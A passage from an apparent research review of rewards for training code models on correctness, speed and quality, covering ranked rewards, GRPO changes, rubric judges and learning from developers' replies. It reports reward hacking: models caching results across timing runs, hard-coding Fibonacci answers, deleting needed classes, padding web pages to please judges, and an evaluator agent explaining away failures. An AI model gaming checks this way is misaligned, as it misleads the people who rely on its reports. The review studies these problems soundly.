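Seconds are hard to compare across problems. Saving half a second may require a new algorithm on one problem and a trivial edit on another. Ranking against human solutions puts all problems on one scale. For each test, the software calculates what share of the human solutions ran faster than the generated program, and it averages these shares over the tests to get $\bar p$. The most successful reward is then

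$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the program is correct and } \bar p \le 0.30, \\ -1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If 10%, 20% and 45% of the human solutions beat a correct program on three tests, the average is 25%, so the program earns a reward of 1. Averaging over many tests also cancels much of the remaining noise. Scores of this kind changed by only about 3 percentile points on repeated measurements, while strong and weak solutions were 47 points apart.

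This is a threshold reward of the kind described earlier, and it gives a correct but slow program the same score as a wrong one. Only correct programs earn the reward, so the update never reinforces fast, wrong code.

Chambon and colleagues also tried rewards without human rankings in the formula. One is an ordinary pass-or-fail reward with a strict time limit on each test. Others leave out tests on which human solutions run too long, or base each test's limit on the running times of good human solutions.

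These options and their settings make far too many combinations to train. One run of the 7B model takes eight machines with NVIDIA's H100 processors about a day, and a 32B run takes 32 machines a day and a half. The team therefore built a simulator that replaces the model's programs with human solutions of known speed. It calculates the reward each solution would get and checks whether better solutions consistently get higher rewards. Among the rewards that were then used in real training, this consistency correlated at 0.79 with the final p30 score, while the amount of noise in the simulated rewards had no correlation with that score.

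### Changes to GRPO

Even a well-ordered reward needs a training method that can cope with rare and uncertain successes. Chambon and colleagues made several changes:

- They sampled more programs per problem, 16 in the main runs, so that fewer groups had equal rewards.
- They enlarged the training batches, which averages out timing errors. Depending on the reward, this raised correctness by 10–25% and the p30 score by up to 60%, both in relative terms.
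- They stopped dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.
- They divided the loss by a fixed length and no longer by the length of each answer, which had penalised long wrong answers too little.
- They discarded programs more than 30 training steps old, because the timing service might have been faster or slower when it measured them.

Dividing advantages by the standard deviation would make the update depend most on isolated successes, which are also the ones most likely to be timing accidents. If only one of 16 programs earns 1 and the others earn −1, the mean is −0.875 and the successful program's advantage is 1.875. If half the programs succeed, each success has an advantage of 1. The division raises the 1.875 to 3.87 and leaves the 1 unchanged. Leaving out the division ruined the output format in the GDPO experiment on tool calls, but that experiment added two separate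 rewards, whereas this one has a single reward with two values.

### Results for the 7B model

The last column below is the p50 score divided by correctness, which gives the share of correct programs that rank in the faster half.

| Reward for Qwen 2.5 7B | Correct | p50 | p30 | Correct programs in the faster half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only, original tests | 43.5% | 18.0% | 7.7% | 41% |
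| Tests only, enriched tests | 46.9% | 20.6% | 9.3% | 44% |
| Plain running time, enriched tests | 43.1% | 21.7% | 10.9% | 50% |
| Time limit of 0.5 seconds per test | 47.3% | 29.4% | 17.5% | 62% |
| Rank in the top 30% | 46.2% | 31.3% | 19.1% | 68% |

The ranked reward added 10.7 points at p50 compared with test-only training on the same enriched tests. Correctness was 0.7 points lower, within the variation between repeated runs. The model also found fast solutions that it had rarely or never produced before. With ten attempts per problem, it solved 56.1% of problems at p50, compared with 41.1% after ordinary test-only training.

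The time-limit reward achieved most of the gain without ranking programs against human solutions. This is evidence that the gain from the ranking reward did not come mainly from the model learning peculiarities of the measure, which also ranks programs against human solutions. Developers who have no pool of human solutions can use a time limit instead, provided they can find the right one. With a limit of two seconds instead of half a second, the p50 score was only 22.1%.

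Several other rewards made programs faster at the expense of correctness:

| Reward for Qwen 2.5 7B | Correct | p50 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed only | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and speed as separate tasks | 30.3% | 21.8% |
| Sum of correctness and speed | 35.8% | 25.4% |
| Time limits from the best 20% of human solutions | 39.2% | 26.6% |

The sum failed because fast, wrong code still earned part of the reward, the same flaw that made the empty program attractive in the earlier example. With the same sum, the stronger model, CWM 32B, lost less than two points of correctness. As with the analyser rewards, a badly designed formula harmed the weaker model more.

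Finer grading didn't help the 7B model either. When correct programs received a reward between 0 and 1 based on their exact rank, the p50 score was 24.3%. Chambon and colleagues suspect that a simple threshold keeps much of the timing noise out of the update.

### Larger models and unfamiliar problems

The team repeated the main experiments with Qwen 2.5 32B and with CWM 32B, a code model from Meta. They also tested all the models on LiveCodeBench, whose problems come from outside DMC-Optim. LiveCodeBench's tests are too short for reliable rankings, so the team compared models directly by taking each model's median-speed passing program for each problem and checking which was faster. The last column shows how often the model's program was faster than that of its counterpart from ordinary test-only training, excluding ties.

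| Model and reward | Correct on DMC-Optim | p50 | Correct on LiveCodeBench | Faster than test-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, tests only | 43.5% | 18.0% | 44.2% | – |
| with enriched tests | 46.9% | 20.6% | 42.1% | 62.1% |
| with ranked reward | 46.2% | 31.3% | 40.6% | 68.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, tests only | 54.8% | 21.1% | 52.7% | – |
| with enriched tests | 60.0% | 28.7% | 51.9% | 72.5% |
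| with ranked reward | 55.7% | 39.6% | 49.1% | 72.9% |
| CWM 32B, tests only | 69.8% | 30.7% | 56.4% | – |
| with enriched tests | 71.5% | 35.6% | 55.2% | 69.3% |
| with ranked reward | 70.2% | 50.4% | 53.9% | 82.9% |

The paper concludes that the ranked reward preserves correctness, which is true compared with ordinary test-only training. But Qwen 2.5 32B lost 4.3 points of correctness compared with training on the enriched tests, which is the fairer comparison because the ranked reward uses them too. A graded reward that gave some credit to slow but correct programs did better on this model, with 59.3% correct and 37.6% at p50. The advice to use a single threshold may therefore not hold for every model.

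On LiveCodeBench, all three models wrote faster programs but were correct less often. The speed advantage over training on enriched tests alone was large for CWM but almost nil for Qwen 2.5 32B. Chambon and colleagues note that they measured correctness there without a time limit, so slow programs weren't penalized. They also note that with ten attempts per problem, CWM solved almost as many as before (65.6% compared with 66.3%). They expect longer training to bring single-attempt accuracy back up as well, but didn't test this.

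The runs also show that when the reward leaves out speed, a model can learn to solve more problems without solving more of them quickly. Between steps 1,000 and 10,000 of ordinary test-only training, Qwen 2.5 32B's correctness rose from 49.2% to 54.8%, while its p50 score went from 22.2% to 21.1%. In the terms used earlier, this is neglect, with no clear sign of active harm.

### The trade-off between correctness and speed

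The losses on LiveCodeBench could come from a poor reward or from a real conflict between correctness and speed. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, looked for such a conflict in training that rewarded only passing tests. They trained copies of the same model on the same problems and varied only the size of the tests used for the reward. One copy had to pass only the tests with inputs shorter than 100 characters, another those shorter than 1,000, and so on up to the full set. A slow program can pass the small tests but runs out of time on the large ones.

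On hard LiveCodeBench problems, training a 32B model on the full set of tests, rather than only those with inputs under 1,000 characters, cut the share of programs that exceeded a time or memory limit from 17.3% to 8.7%. But the share that gave wrong answers or crashed rose from 37.5% to 49.0%. The share of problems solved stayed nearly the same across the levels of strictness. In theory, stricter tests should produce better programs without this trade-off, since any program that passes the full set also passes the small tests.

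The likely reason is that fast algorithms are harder to get right. A model trained on small tests can use the slow but simple method of trying every possibility, while one trained on large tests attempts a faster algorithm and makes more mistakes. Zheng and colleagues followed individual problems from the loosest tests to the strictest and found that 43.7% of the failures due to slow code became wrong answers.

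A test failure counts the same whether the program was too slow or gave a wrong answer, but the difference may matter to a user. When the researchers allowed 100 times as long, between 16% and 40% of the too-slow programs passed every test. A club with forty members could use such a program for its address list, but it couldn't use a wrong answer. If the training data can't show how large the user's inputs will be, training with stricter tests may replace a program the user could have used with one they couldn't.

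The conflict appears on problems near the limit of a model's ability. The 32B model showed it on hard problems, while a 7B model already showed it on medium ones. CWM's results fit this pattern. With the ranked reward, its correctness changed by less than two points on easy and medium LiveCodeBench problems but fell from 29.8% to 25.8% on hard ones. Enriched tests without ranking had already lowered it to 26.9%, so the ranked reward caused only a small part of the fall.

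Developers can also move along this trade-off after training. Zheng and colleagues took the weights $\theta_{\text{loose}}$ of a model trained on small tests and the weights $\theta_{\text{strict}}$ of one trained on the full set, and combined them:

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{loose}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{strict}} .$$

Values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 gave models with intermediate behaviour. Values above 1 gave fewer slow programs and more wrong ones than the strict model. At $\alpha = 2$, correct programs ran 1.14 times as fast as the strict model's on problems that both solved (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 1.27). A company could choose a different balance between speed and correctness for each product without another training run, though values far outside the range from 0 to 1 made the model's output incoherent.

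### Fast compared with what?

A running time means little without something to compare it with. Chambon and colleagues use a pool of human solutions, which most programming tasks don't have. Other teams have tried comparisons that are easier to set up, but each has a weakness.

#### A slow program and an expert's program

Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *RLPF*, use two reference programs per task, a working but slow baseline and an expert's optimised version. If these take $T_b$ and $T_r$ seconds and the model's program takes $T_c$, the main part of the reward is the share of the gap that the model closes:

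$$e = \frac{T_b - T_c}{T_b - T_r},$$

limited to values between 0 and 1. If the baseline takes ten seconds, the expert's version two and the model's four, then $e$ is 0.75. Beating the baseline adds 0.16, and matching the expert adds 0.10. Every correct program gets at least 0.15.

Failed programs get a reward between −0.05 and 0.10, depending on how far they progress. A program that runs but gives a wrong answer gets the highest of these rewards. An answer with no code gets the lowest, whereas the analyser reward would have ranked it first. Because the rewards differ, the model can still learn from a group of failed programs.

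Jing and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on tasks in six languages and tested it on 306 others:

| Reward | Correct | Correct and faster than baseline | Correct programs that didn't beat the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.1% | 8.2% | 26.5% |
| Tests only | 50.0% | 31.7% | 36.6% |
| Running time only | 37.9% | 31.7% | 16.4% |
| Staged reward | 54.6% | 46.4% | 15.0% |

The prompt included the baseline and an instruction to make it as fast as possible while keeping it correct. More than a third of the correct programs from test-only training still failed to beat the baseline. The instruction evidently wasn't enough when the reward didn't depend on running time. Training with a reward for running time alone produced fewer slow programs but also fewer correct ones, and it yielded the same number of useful programs as test-only training, 97 of 306.

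Training with the staged reward solved 34 tasks that test-only training had not, but failed on 20 that test-only training had solved. The reported comparisons between rewards may also be less stable than they look. Removing only the 0.10 bonus for matching the expert lowered correctness by 14.7 points, a surprisingly large effect for a bonus that only correct programs can earn. Ten families of similar tasks make up 143 of the 306 test tasks, so whether the model learns one trick can change many results at once. On a different benchmark, the trained model's programs were only 3.9% faster than the untrained model's on problems that both solved.

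#### Other answers to the same prompt

*Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares each correct program with the other correct ones in its group, so it needs no reference program. It measures speed in processor instructions instead of seconds because the instruction count varies less. The slowest correct program gets a reward of 1 and the fastest gets up to 2, depending on how far apart their counts are on a logarithmic scale. Incorrect programs get 0.

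On this scale, two almost equally fast programs get almost equal rewards, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnifies the difference, as it did with the two running times earlier. In the experiments with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, GRPO improved speed quickly, but correctness declined later in training. RLOO, a related method that compares each reward with the average of the others and doesn't divide by the standard deviation, kept correctness steadier but made the programs less efficient. Rounding the rewards before using GRPO gave similar stability. Two teams at different companies found the same weakness in GRPO using different measures of speed.

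Feng and colleagues also advise making a model's code more reliable before making it faster. They first trained on pairs of better and worse answers, with 90% of the pairs concerning correctness, and then used RLOO with the speed reward. Averaged over two benchmarks, correctness rose from 77.4% to 87.6% and the efficiency score from 76.2 to 83.9. One limit of comparing programs within a group is that the least slow one still gets the highest reward even if they all use the same slow algorithm.

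#### The model's own previous version

*Afterburner* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2025) lets the model revise a program repeatedly. In each round, the model receives the current version with its measured performance and writes a new one, and the software keeps the better of the two. The reward adds up terms for format, correctness and improvement over the version the model received. Over ten rounds, the trained 3B model's correctness rose from 47% to 62%, and the share of human solutions it beat on a combined measure of time and memory rose from 31% to 45%.

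The averages don't show that very slow programs became more common after training. The share of programs faster than every human solution rose from 0.67% for the original model to 8.00%, but the share slower than every human solution also rose, from 0.33% to 7.33%. Little of that second increase is explained by the original model failing 72% of the tasks and so having fewer correct programs that could be slow. Among correct programs alone, the share slower than every human solution rose from about 1% to 12%, compared with about 1% for an untrained 7B model with similar correctness.

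Du and colleagues attribute the slow programs to the wider exploration that training encourages. The reward may also have contributed, since halving the running time of a terrible program earns as much for improvement as halving that of a good one. Ranking programs against human solutions would have distinguished between these two cases.

### What a faster time can hide

To find out how a speed reward made programs faster, Chambon and colleagues had a judge model compare pairs of programs, one from a version of CWM trained with the reward and one from a version trained only on tests. The speed-trained model wrote the faster program in 200 of 224 pairs. Among the 174 pairs the judge could classify, 47% of the gains came from faster input or output. Another 34% were small savings, such as stopping a loop early. Only about 15% involved a mathematical shortcut, a better data structure or a better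 algorithm. However, the judge correctly identified the faster program only 68% of the time, and the pairs it couldn't classify may include some of the cleverer changes.

For the address list, replacing the nested loops with a single count matters much more than reading the file in larger pieces, which would hardly help. But both changes earn the same reward if they save the same time on the training tests. The best human solutions were still faster than the speed-trained model's on two-thirds of the problems with a clear difference in speed.

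Some of the speedup also came from removing code that other programs may need. The speed-trained models tended to leave out classes and other interface structure that took a little time to run and had no effect on the training tests. LiveCodeBench normally calls some solutions through such an interface, so the researchers had to run the programs another way. In a real project, every file that called the missing class would stop working.

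Feng and colleagues found reward hacking. Their software ran each program several times and averaged the measurements, and the model learned to add a cache that stored the result of the first run and returned it in later runs. For Fibonacci numbers, the model wrote a table of known answers instead of calculating them. This passed the tests, but the table had no entries for larger inputs. Starting a new process for every run would prevent the cache from being reused, and a test with a larger input would reveal that the program relied on a table.

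The small savings are harder to judge because they are real, but each may make the code slightly harder to read. None of these papers reports how readable or easy to change the faster programs were. Dou and colleagues found that complexity fell after they rewarded speed, which suggests that code can become both faster and easier to read when the gain comes from a simpler algorithm. However, most of CWM's gains did not come from simpler algorithms.

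## Rubric judges and user reactions as rewards

A timer can't measure whether a faster program has become harder to read, and an analyser detects only faults with a predictable form. Someone who reads the code or uses the program can notice much more. Developers have tried to bring such judgements into training by having a judge model score each output against a rubric, or by learning from users' written replies.

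The Qwen Team rate judge models as more faithful than tests but less robust, because a model in training can learn to exploit a judge. Their experiments with web pages in *The Verification Horizon* show this exploitation, and they experiment with users' replies to try to avoid it.

### Scoring a web page from its code and screenshots

A web page can load without errors and still have unreadable text, a broken menu or a button that does nothing. The Qwen Team's simpler judge model receives the user's request, the page's source code and several screenshots, including one with all folded sections opened. It scores each checklist item from 0 to 10 and is instructed to choose the lower score when in doubt.

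The team tried this on 671 tasks with pages from eight models. The checklists averaged 25.9 items across six dimensions: function (37.7% of items), content (19.0%), visual appearance (13.3%), layout (12.9%), ease of use (9.3%) and technical matters (7.2%). Most of these are things a visitor to the page would notice, so how easy the code is to change could count for little.

The judge ranked the eight models much as people did. The team measured this with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With Qwen3.6-Max as the judge, τ was 0.786, meaning that 25 of the 28 pairs were in the same order. With Qwen3.7-Plus, it was 0.714, or 24 pairs. The team also report that rubrics made judge models agree better with people, though their table contains only judges that used a rubric.

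Agreement was far weaker on individual comparisons between two pages, where the judges matched the human verdict in only 34.2% to 41.4% of 15,698 cases. These rates are worse than chance unless a tie was a possible verdict, in which case random guessing would match about a third of the time. Qwen3.6-Max matched the human verdict less often than the other judge, although it was better at ranking models.

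A ranking averages over hundreds of tasks, so many errors cancel out. GRPO, however, compares answers to the same prompt, which is the kind of comparison the judges got wrong most often. Random mistakes would still average out over many groups, as timing noise does, but a consistent preference for something irrelevant would remain, and training would strengthen it.

The Qwen Team found such a preference when they trained models against judges that didn't operate the page. The models wrote more and more CSS and JavaScript, the code that controls a page's appearance and behaviour, because the extra code raised their scores. Kadam cites a similar finding by Singhal and colleagues that longer responses accounted for much of the improvement in chat models' reward. Analysers create the opposite incentive because they can find a fault in any added line, which a judge model may treat as evidence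 that the program meets another requirement.

### Operating the page in a browser

Suppose a user wants a page with a box for email addresses and a button that lists the repeated ones. The screenshot shows the button, and the code contains a function for it. But the code connects the function to a misspelt button name, so clicking the button does nothing. A judge that only reads the code and looks at the screenshot can easily miss this.

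The team's interactive judge has the page operated before scoring it:

1. Software opens the page and records its elements, its current state and the keys it responds to. It also draws up one checklist of critical requirements and another of details.
2. A planner model writes a complete list of actions, such as filling in the box and clicking the button.
3. A browser carries out the actions while software records the screen, changes to the page and any error messages.
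4. A judge model scores frames from the recording, together with the source code, against the checklists.

The planner writes the whole list of actions before the first click. This takes less compute than having an agent choose each action after seeing the result of the last, and one bad choice can't lead to another. But if a click opens an unexpected window, the planner can't change the remaining actions.

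In the team's training curves, the model trained with the interactive judge reached higher test scores than the models trained with two static judges, and its output length stayed stable. The team attribute this to basing the reward on the page's behaviour, not its source code. That can't be the whole explanation, because the judge model still receives the source code. Perhaps the recording lets the judge check whether the code does what it appears to do, so that code with no visible effect gets a lower reward. The judge may still have loopholes that longer training would reveal. For example, a page that showed the same two addresses after every click could pass if the planner clicked only once.

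The team also used the judge to select training examples. An unfinished version of Qwen3.7-Plus wrote four pages per request, and the team fine-tuned it on the pages the judge selected. Its score on a benchmark with human evaluators rose from 78 to 84, and its rating on QwenWebBench, an automated benchmark, rose from 1,509 to 1,545. The human evaluation is better evidence because it is independent of the interactive judge, which the team also uses to score QwenWebBench. Repeating parts of the QwenWebBench scoring changed a model's rating by up to 30.4 points, so the 36-point gain is only a little larger than the noise.

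Neither result shows how much the judge's choices contributed, because there was no comparison with fine-tuning on randomly chosen pages. The team did make such a comparison for a harder task, writing a whole repository from a description. There an evaluator agent turned the description into a checklist, inspected and ran the code, and gave it an overall score. These are the results of fine-tuning Qwen 3.6 Turbo on different sets of attempts:

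| Training data | Number of attempts | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.41 |
| Random selection | 9,139 | 21.61 |
| Selected by the evaluator | 9,139 | 23.52 |
| All attempts that passed simple checks | 19,050 | 24.75 |

Most of the improvement came from having any examples, and the evaluator's selection added 1.9 points. Using all the examples worked even better but required more training.

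The evaluator agent also needed a lot of supervision. At first it often read the code without running it. It sometimes fixed bugs before scoring the repository, ran the other model's tests instead of its own, or explained away failures. Over four versions of its instructions, the share of tasks on which it picked the best of up to four repositories rose from 57.9% to 67.4%. A fifth version with more detailed rules lowered the share to 59.6%, so adding rules whenever a judge makes a mistake can eventually make the judge less accurate.

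### Turning developers' replies into labels

The person who made a request knows more about what they wanted than any judge model does. The Qwen Team collected 125,528 sessions in which senior software engineers at the company used a coding assistant in their daily work. The engineers' replies often showed what they thought of the assistant's previous response, although they didn't give scores.

A judge model, Qwen 3.6 Plus, labelled each reply as positive, negative or neutral and had to cite the words that supported the label. "Do it" after a proposed plan is positive. An error message pasted without comment is negative, because the code evidently failed. A reply containing both praise and criticism counts as negative, and the judge should lean towards neutral when a reply is ambiguous.

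Leaving out the opening requests, 76.6% of the replies were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. The judge also chose a reason for each negative label:

| Reason | Share of negative replies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Execution error | 56.6% | A height limit still has no effect |
| Misunderstanding | 21.1% | The assistant changed the button in the list instead of the one in the pop-up |
| Omission | 8.9% | The assistant left out a required time window |
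| Unrequested action | 6.3% | The user wants the previous colours back |
| Inefficiency | 4.9% | Nothing has happened for almost half an hour |
| Communication | 2.1% | The user wants a few paragraphs instead of many fragments |

None of these categories is specifically about readability, security or the speed of the finished program. Engineers did complain about code quality, but the judge filed those complaints under headings for other problems. It chose "unrequested action" when one engineer asked why the assistant had bypassed a method written for the purpose, and "misunderstanding" when another rejected a database design. The published shares therefore can't show how often users objected to code that worked but was badly designed.

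### Training on the labels

The team compared three ways of training on these sessions. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model to imitate all the assistant's responses equally, including those users rejected. Reweighted fine-tuning gives text from praised responses a weight of 1.2, neutral ones 1.0 and rejected ones 0.8, so the model still learns to imitate rejected responses, but less strongly.

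The third method, Span-KTO, makes rejected responses less likely. It adapts Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), a training method that needs only a good or bad label for each response, not pairs of responses to compare. Each span $S_k$ is the assistant's complete response to one user request. The method first calculates how much more likely the model now makes that response than a frozen copy from before training did:

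$$r_k = \log \frac{P_{\text{new}}(S_k \mid c_k)}{P_{\text{old}}(S_k \mid c_k)} .$$

Here $c_k$ is the conversation up to that point, $P_{\text{new}}$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole response, and $P_{\text{old}}$ is the probability that the frozen copy gives to it. Subtracting a running average $z$ of recent values gives $a_k = r_k - z$, and the loss for the response is

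$$\ell_k = \begin{cases} -\lambda_w\,\sigma(\beta a_k) & \text{if the user's reaction was positive,} \\ -\lambda_l\,\sigma(-\beta a_k) & \text{if it was negative.} \end{cases}$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\lambda_w$ and $\lambda_l$ are weights. Training reduces the loss, so it raises $a_k$ for praised responses and lowers it for rejected ones. The constant $\beta$ controls how quickly the effect fades. With $\beta = 0.01$, the setting that worked best, the push against a rejected response is strongest at $a_k = 0$ and falls to about 42% of that at $a_k = -200$. This keeps training from focusing mostly on responses that the model has already become unlikely to give. For neutral responses, training uses ordinary imitation.

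Span-KTO learns from user reactions in old conversations. Unlike GRPO, it doesn't have the model make new attempts, so it isn't reinforcement learning in the sense of the training loop described at the beginning.

Span-KTO scored highest on all five benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, it solved 59.8% of problems, compared with 54.2% for ordinary fine-tuning. On the company's internal Aone-bench, the score rose from 14.8% to 28.1%. On OctoBench, which measures how well an agent follows the instructions of its software environment, Span-KTO scored 67.4%, compared with 67.0% for reweighting and 62.3% for ordinary fine-tuning.

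Span-KTO's advantage over reweighting depends on careful tuning. Averaged over three versions of SWE-bench, ordinary fine-tuning scored 41.8% and the best reweighting 44.4%. Span-KTO scored 47.8% with $\beta = 0.01$, but only 43.8% with $\beta = 0.02$. Reweighting was also sensitive to its settings. Lowering the weight of rejected responses from 0.8 to 0.5 reduced the average to 35.1%, and leaving them out gave 37.2%. A rejected response may contain many sensible steps and one mistake, so discarding all of it wastes useful examples.

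The team also had a judge rate the agents' behaviour on SWE-bench Verified. On problems the agents failed to solve, Span-KTO improved the efficiency score by 34.5% and the communication score by 26.5%. An agent that wastes less time and explains clearly what went wrong is more useful even when it fails. But these scores measure how the agent works rather than the quality of its code, and the benchmarks measured whether agents completed tasks and followed instructions. It therefore remains unknown whether learning from engineers' reactions made the code easier to maintain.

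### Unfair, silent and unrepresentative users

Users sometimes blame an assistant for doing what they asked, so the labelling judge separately recorded whether each reaction was fair. It rated 98.9% of users' evaluations as reasonable, and flagged about 0.8% of the negative labels as unfair so that developers could remove them or give them less weight. These figures may be too favourable to the users, because the team's software removed long tool outputs and reduced the assistant's tool calls to summaries before labelling. The judge's input showed when a user blamed the assistant for a bug, but often contained little evidence about whether the assistant had caused it.

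A bigger problem is that the neutral label covers both good work and faults that nobody has noticed yet. The Qwen Team observe that satisfied users usually go straight to their next request, and the judge's instructions don't count this as approval. Suppose the assistant writes the tangled address function for a club with forty members. It works, so the user asks for something else. If the club's list later grows to 100,000 addresses, the complaint will come in a different conversation, perhaps to a different assistant, and the original response will stay neutral. This affects maintainability most, because its benefits appear only when someone changes the code.

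The last response in a session never gets a reply. The dataset has 535,737 rounds, each with a user's message and the assistant's response, so the 125,528 final responses make up nearly a quarter of all responses.

Senior engineers at a single company are also unusual users. They probably read more of the code than a hobbyist would and object to things a hobbyist wouldn't notice, which helps when learning about quality. But their preferences include the company's conventions, and the largest gain was on the company's own benchmark, which may partly reflect those conventions.

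The Qwen Team did not train a reward model on the reactions, because the model being trained could learn to exploit it. A model trained on fixed conversations cannot try out ways of pleasing the user. That protection weakens if developers release the trained model, collect new reactions and train on those, as the team hope to do. If users accept confident reports of success without checking them, those reports will earn better labels than honest accounts of what is unfinished. The chat models described earlier learned to invent details under a similar incentive.

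### Reward models for particular qualities

General-purpose judge models follow written instructions about what to value. Developers can also train a model specifically to score code. Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026), in *Themis*, did this for five criteria: correctness, speed, memory use, security, and readability together with maintainability. Their reward models learn from pairs of programs in which one is better. For a task $x$ and a criterion $p$, the model gives each program a score $r$, and training adjusts the scores so that

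$$P(\text{A is better than B}) = \sigma\big(r(p, x, \text{A}) - r(p, x, \text{B})\big)$$

is high when A is the better program. Many of the more than 350,000 training pairs come from changes to GitHub projects. If a developer changed a file only to improve its style, for example, the new version counts as better than the old one. Several language models had to agree that the change had a single clear purpose, and a model then wrote an instruction that the code could have answered.

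The table shows how often different reward models picked the better program in a separate set of about 8,900 pairs. Guessing would give 50%.

| Reward model | Correctness | Speed | Memory | Readability and maintainability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceCodeRM-32B | 73.7% | 57.9% | 40.5% | 46.4% | 49.6% |
| Athene-RM-70B | 87.7% | 67.1% | 77.2% | 75.5% | 78.3% |
| Themis-RM-8B, trained on correctness only | 90.3% | 58.8% | 70.1% | 62.3% | 75.6% |
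| Themis-RM-8B | 91.8% | 83.7% | 92.0% | 86.1% | 93.3% |

Learning to recognise correct code evidently doesn't teach a model much about readable code. Training on readability pairs alone gave only 71.1% accuracy on readability, so the other criteria must have helped. Naming only the relevant criterion in the prompt also helped, as accuracy on readability fell from 86.1% to 82.5% when the prompt listed all five.

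Paul and colleagues call existing reward models largely unusable for the other qualities. That is fair for AceCodeRM-32B, but Athene-RM-70B scores well above chance on all of them. Part of Themis's lead may also come from the test itself, because about 91% of the readability pairs are style changes from GitHub, the same kind of data Themis was trained on, though from other repositories and a later period. The labels also show only which version a developer preferred at the time, not which one later proved easier to change.

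Resistance to manipulation matters as much as accuracy in a reward model. Paul and colleagues tested the models on pairs of correct and incorrect programs with added tricks designed to fool a judge. Themis-RM-8B picked the correct program in 72% to 75% of these pairs, and the 32B version in 81% to 83%. Some popular reward models were close to chance. The test covered only correctness, and its tricks were fixed in advance, whereas a code generator can develop new ones during training. The experiments did not include training a code generator with Themis, so its robustness in that setting is unknown.

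### Rubrics based on the project's own code

A reward model that scores readability in general doesn't account for the fact that a particular project already has a function for printing warnings. FrontierCode solved this by having maintainers spend over 40 hours on each task, which is too expensive for training. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 explore the repository and write the rubric for about 25 cents per task.

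Each rubric covers four areas: whether the changes are small and in the right place, whether they meet the request, whether the agent avoided cheating or needless restructuring, and whether the code should run properly. Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 3. GPT-5 decides whether a patch meets each criterion, without running any code, and the patch's score is the weighted share of criteria it meets.

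The researchers used the rubrics to choose among 16 patches for each problem in SWE-bench Verified. With patches from Qwen3-32B, the chosen patch passed the tests 40.6% of the time, compared with 22.6% for a random choice and 51.4% for a perfect choice. When Claude wrote the rubric from the problem description alone, the result was 4.0 points lower, though the loss was only 1.4 points for another model's patches. A criterion written without access to the code might require a change to the file that generates the HTML, while one written with access could name the exact class to change. The more specific criterion is easier to check but may penalise a good solution that changes the code elsewhere. Even the projects' own human-written patches averaged only 0.82 on these rubrics, losing points mainly for where and how much they changed the code.

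Rubrics are most interesting as a reward when every patch in a group passes its tests, because the test scores then cancel out and the rubric alone determines the advantages. Raghavendra and colleagues examined passing patches with rubric scores below 0.7 and had GPT-5 classify the failed criteria. GPT-5 considered 54% of them useful, mostly because the patch had missed the root cause or an unusual case. The other 46% were redundant, too specific or in conflict with the task. Nearly half of the deductions on such low-scoring patches would therefore push the model in an unwanted direction.

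*Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) later found a smaller benefit when using the same approach to choose among eight attempts by newer models. The approach raised the success rate from 58.6% to 62.8% for Nemotron 3 Ultra and from 64.5% to 65.6% for Qwen 3.6 27B. For Qwen, two or more attempts tied for the top score on 88.8% of the tasks. Once a model meets nearly every criterion, the rubric gives little help in choosing between its attempts, which is also the problem with a test that every program passes.

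### Reinforcement learning with rubrics

Yao, Zeng and colleagues also trained a 9B model with rubric scores as the reward. A stronger model wrote a rubric for each task after seeing earlier attempts and their test results. During training, the software stopped each attempt partway, and a judge scored the agent's work so far, for instance on whether it had reproduced the bug. The rubric reward and the test result agreed on only about 60–65% of pairs, yet the trained model solved 51.6% of problems, compared with 49.7% after training on test results from complete attempts. Training also used 52.7% fewer tokens.

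A noisy reward can therefore work about as well as tests, at least when earlier test results have shaped the rubrics. The researchers also reduced the effect of the noise by discarding groups of attempts that the judge scored almost the same and by not dividing advantages by the standard deviation.

Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, kept the tests and added a rubric score $s$ between 0 and 1:

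$$R = \begin{cases} \gamma + (1-\gamma)\,s & \text{if the tests pass,} \\ (1-\gamma)\,s & \text{if they fail,} \end{cases} \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} < \gamma < 1 .$$

With $\gamma = 0.7$, failing attempts get a reward of at most 0.3 and passing ones at least 0.7, so a failing attempt always ranks below a passing one, whatever their rubric scores. The rubric covers how the agent works, for example whether it edits the relevant functions and avoids repeating useless tests. Compared with test-only training, the share of solved problems rose from 61.1% to 63.5% for a 30B model and from 36.2% to 38.9% for a 4B model, and both models used about 10% fewer tokens.

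When every attempt in a group fails, the gap between passing and failing scores offers no protection because only the rubric scores differ. Han and colleagues divide by the standard deviation, so the best-scoring failure gets a large positive advantage. This is useful if that attempt came closer to a solution. If it only looked more orderly, training reinforces the appearance of good work, much as rewards from an analyser can reinforce empty files.

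In both experiments, the rubrics mainly rewarded a sensible way of working, and the researchers measured the number of problems solved and tokens used. A rubric could also reward clear names or the reuse of existing functions, but these results don't show how that would affect the code.

### What OpenAI has disclosed about rewarding style

At least one large developer, OpenAI, has trained for such preferences. In an addendum to the system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) reports training codex-1, a version of o3 for software engineering, with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks so that its code "closely mirrors human style and PR [pull request] preferences". Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Codex Team*, an investment firm's summary of an interview with the developers, mentions matching a project's code style, describing pull requests properly, writing thorough tests and producing code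 that a project could merge.

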